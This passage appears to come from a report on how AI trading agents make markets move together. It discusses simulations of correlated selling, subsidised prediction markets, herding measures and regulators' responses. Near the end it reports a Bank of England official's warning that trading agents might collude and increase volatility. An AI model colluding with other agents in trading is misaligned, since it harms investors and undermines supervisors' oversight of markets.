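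Using different models doesn't help when everyone reads the same misleading text. Ross and colleagues divide an agent's error into a part shared by its model family, a part shared by all agents, and a part unique to that agent. Mixing families averages out only the family errors. The misleading commentary in their experiment affected every agent, whatever its model. Traders would also need different sources, preferably with facts that other traders don't have.

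The CFA Institute report suggests training groups of models with a reward for disagreeing with each other. This could help if the models disagree because they have learned different things. Making them disagree at random reduces accuracy, as Begin and colleagues found at the highest temperature. A trader also has little reason to accept worse forecasts to improve prices for others.

### Changing how agents sell

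*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) found that using different models made no difference to market-wide selling in a simulation of household portfolios managed by AI. Using different models might have been expected to prevent crashes, since their users would be less likely to sell together.

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and don't run a language model. Each gets its opinions about 20 large American shares from one of a few AI providers, and the opinions are about as alike as Ross and colleagues found real models to be. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after losing 15%. Together the agents own 5% of the market. Kohli measured how far their trading pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases, and tried several remedies.

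| Change | Effect on the size of these falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one with 80% of clients | +0.2% |
| More personal opinions for each client | +6% |
| Large random variation in each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' total daily trading when it is heavy | −35% |
| Giving agents different settings for their selling rules | −52% |
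| Slower trades, the trading limit and different settings together | −63% |

Opinions made little difference because an agent that starts to like one share usually sells another to buy it, which moves money between companies, whereas the selling rules make agents sell everything at once. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, while the random variation cost them about 2.3% a year, mostly because it made their agents trade far more.

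The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When all agents reacted to volatility, giving the agents different settings cut the falls by 65%, and slower trading cut the falls by 19%. When all agents reacted to losses, slower trading cut the falls by 34%, and the effect of different settings was too small to distinguish from zero.

Using several providers did help when one of them made a mistake. A falsely pessimistic signal from the provider with 80% of clients lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the signal came from one of ten equal providers. When every provider sent the false signal, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases. Kohli also recommends model variety to reduce crowding in individual shares, but the evidence for that is weaker. Among agents that traded boldly on their opinions, ten equal providers reduced the resulting mispricing by only about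 5%, compared with 15% for more personal opinions.

Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with agents owning 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the combined remedy and by 2.5 with it, though the margin of error on the second figure is as large as the figure itself.

Kohli's simulation has no investors who buy bargains when the agents sell. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, doubling the number of such buyers was enough to prevent a crash. Kohli's agents also have no information about the companies, so every price change they cause counts as an error. If real agents were selling on correct news, slowing them down would also delay that news from reaching prices. And although slowing agents down can stop forced selling from drowning out the information in a price, it gives nobody a new reason to gather independent information.

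### Paying for private information

A prediction market that uses the logarithmic scoring rule can pay people for research, because its operator expects to lose money to anyone who improves the price. The operator's loss has a limit. Before anyone trades, the cost function C equals b × ln 2. If traders buy q "yes" contracts and push the price almost to $1, C is then almost exactly q, so they have paid about q − b × ln 2. If the event happens, the operator owes them q, and loses

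b × ln 2

With b = 100, the operator can lose at most about $69 on a yes/no question that opens at $0.50, however many people trade.

The limit on the sponsor's loss makes a subsidy easy to budget for, but much of the money can go to people who copy an AI. In the example of the factory that may close, copiers had moved the price to $0.70, which left Tess an expected profit of $12, too little to cover her $20 of research. A sponsor could raise b to 172, which would increase her expected profit to $20 and the largest possible loss to $119. But the copiers' expected profit would then be $43, for supplying a forecast that anyone could have looked up.

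Opening the market at $0.70 would cut the sponsor's expected payout from $63 to $20, all of which would go to Tess, because the copiers would have no reason to trade. But the sponsor would risk a larger loss, which could reach 172 × ln(1/0.3), or $207, if traders pushed the price towards zero and the factory stayed open. The copiers would also start to profit again if their AI changed its forecast after the market opened.

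Traders have little reason to fund such markets, because everyone can read the price whether or not they helped pay for it. A company might pay to find out whether a product will be ready on time, since its employees know things that managers don't. A public agency might pay for early warning of a disease outbreak or a factory closure. At b = 100, a thousand questions would cost at most about $69,000, but the $69 or so for each question would buy only an hour or two of somebody's time. At b = 10,000, the maximum cost is about $6,900 a question, which could pay for serious research.

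Public funding can also be politically difficult. In 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East after senators attacked it as betting on terrorism.

Subsidies suit questions whose answers depend on scattered local facts and become known soon. They add less when the answer is in public documents that AI already reads well. If a question takes ten years to settle, even a well-paid researcher has to wait for the money. Subsidies are unsuitable for some questions because the people with the best information could profit by breaking a duty of secrecy, or by causing the event themselves, as a factory manager could.

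Shares have no operator to pay this kind of subsidy. But a sponsor could open a market on the garden-tool maker's next sales figure, and investors could use that market's price when they value the company.

### Measuring how alike traders are

A lender could judge a price better by knowing how many independent opinions went into it. Kohli proposes a way to estimate this number without revealing anybody's trades. Each trader's daily net order becomes a score with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the platform adds up the scores of all N traders to get S. Then

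effective number = N² / (average of S² over many days)

For 100 traders who act independently, S² averages 100, so the effective number is 100. If all 100 always do the same thing, S² averages 10,000 and the effective number is 1. Several platforms could combine their totals and add random noise to protect individual clients. With 100,000 clients, the strongest privacy setting Kohli tested typically changed the estimate by only 0.2%.

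This method measures how similar people's trades are, not how similar their errors are, so it can't distinguish a sound reaction to news from a copied mistake. Prediction markets could do better by collecting traders' forecasts and comparing the errors once the outcome is known.

In 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that neither the concentration of AI providers nor the similarity of agents' trades helped predict market-wide selling. A measure that combined the size of swings in the agents' trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices predicted 56% of the variation in that selling.

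A simpler proposal is to have firms report which AI models they use. Li and Bandyopadhyay's layoff experiment shows that this could reveal little. A standard index of how concentrated orders were among the three models was 0.44 for both versions of the announcement, although the leading model changed from Qwen to Mistral and selling turned into buying. Regulators would need to know which models were placing orders and whether they were buying or selling. The theoretical model of market stability in Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes supervisors' ability to see what AI agents are doing, but the paper doesn't estimate how much this would help.

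### What regulators have done

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has the most detailed proposals for data collection. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that few authorities collect data on whether AI makes markets move together. Fewer than half of those surveyed collect any AI monitoring data every year, and none collect it more than once a year.

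The FSB suggests counting how many firms use each popular model and its training data, and tracking how much AI systems can do without human approval. It also suggests looking for links between AI use and price movements, and cites Cheng and colleagues' work on ChatGPT outages as an early example. These measures are indirect because regulators have no direct way to measure how AI models interact in markets. The FSB has so far found little evidence that similar AI behaviour affects market outcomes.

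In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial firms, covering their governance and how they develop and use AI. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* (2026) reported that a final version was due later that year. A well-governed firm can catch a faulty model before using it to trade, but it may still use the same model as its rivals.

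The Bank of England has focused on whether AI agents could worsen a crash. In April 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told a parliamentary committee that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risks could grow quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such risks, had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*).

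The parliamentary committee had called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden agreed that stress tests are useful and described work on AI scenarios, including simulations of when trading agents might herd and whether changing their goals could prevent it. She returned to the subject in June in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to study herding. They are also considering circuit breakers or emergency switches that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI caused a crash.

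Its warnings continued in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall said trading agents might collude and make markets more volatile. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee had examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. All this work addresses stability, which is only part of the problem. A trading halt can stop a crash, but it also stops new information from reaching the price, and prices in a calm market can still reflect little information.

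Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2021 to 2025, warned in a 2020 paper with Lily Bailey that similar AI models could increase herding. In 2023 the SEC issued its main proposal on AI, a rule on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, but withdrew it in June 2025. The rule would have addressed firms that use such software to put their own profits ahead of their customers' interests. It would not have stopped many firms from using the same mistaken model when no conflict of interest was involved.

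### Whether competition is enough

The investment industry's answer to all these proposals is that markets already reward people for being different. The CFA Institute report argues that investors still have a reason to look for information others lack, even when everyone has the same AI. Correcting the common forecast's errors can also be profitable.

Some evidence supports this. Analysts at banks that invested in AI seem to have spent the time they saved on gathering information. But funds that hired AI experts put more effort into predicting the next year's profits and less into predicting more distant ones, so competition can also push many investors in the same direction. A trader is rewarded only through the profit she can keep, and a lender who uses the price to set the terms of a loan pays her nothing.

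Besides relying on competition, the CFA Institute report recommends that firms simulate what happens when many AI systems react to the same shock, and that they search their own models for weaknesses that agreement with other models could hide. Firms have good reason to run these tests, but mainly to protect their own money. A fund that learns its trade is crowded can sell before the others do, but that doesn't help a lender judge what the company is worth.
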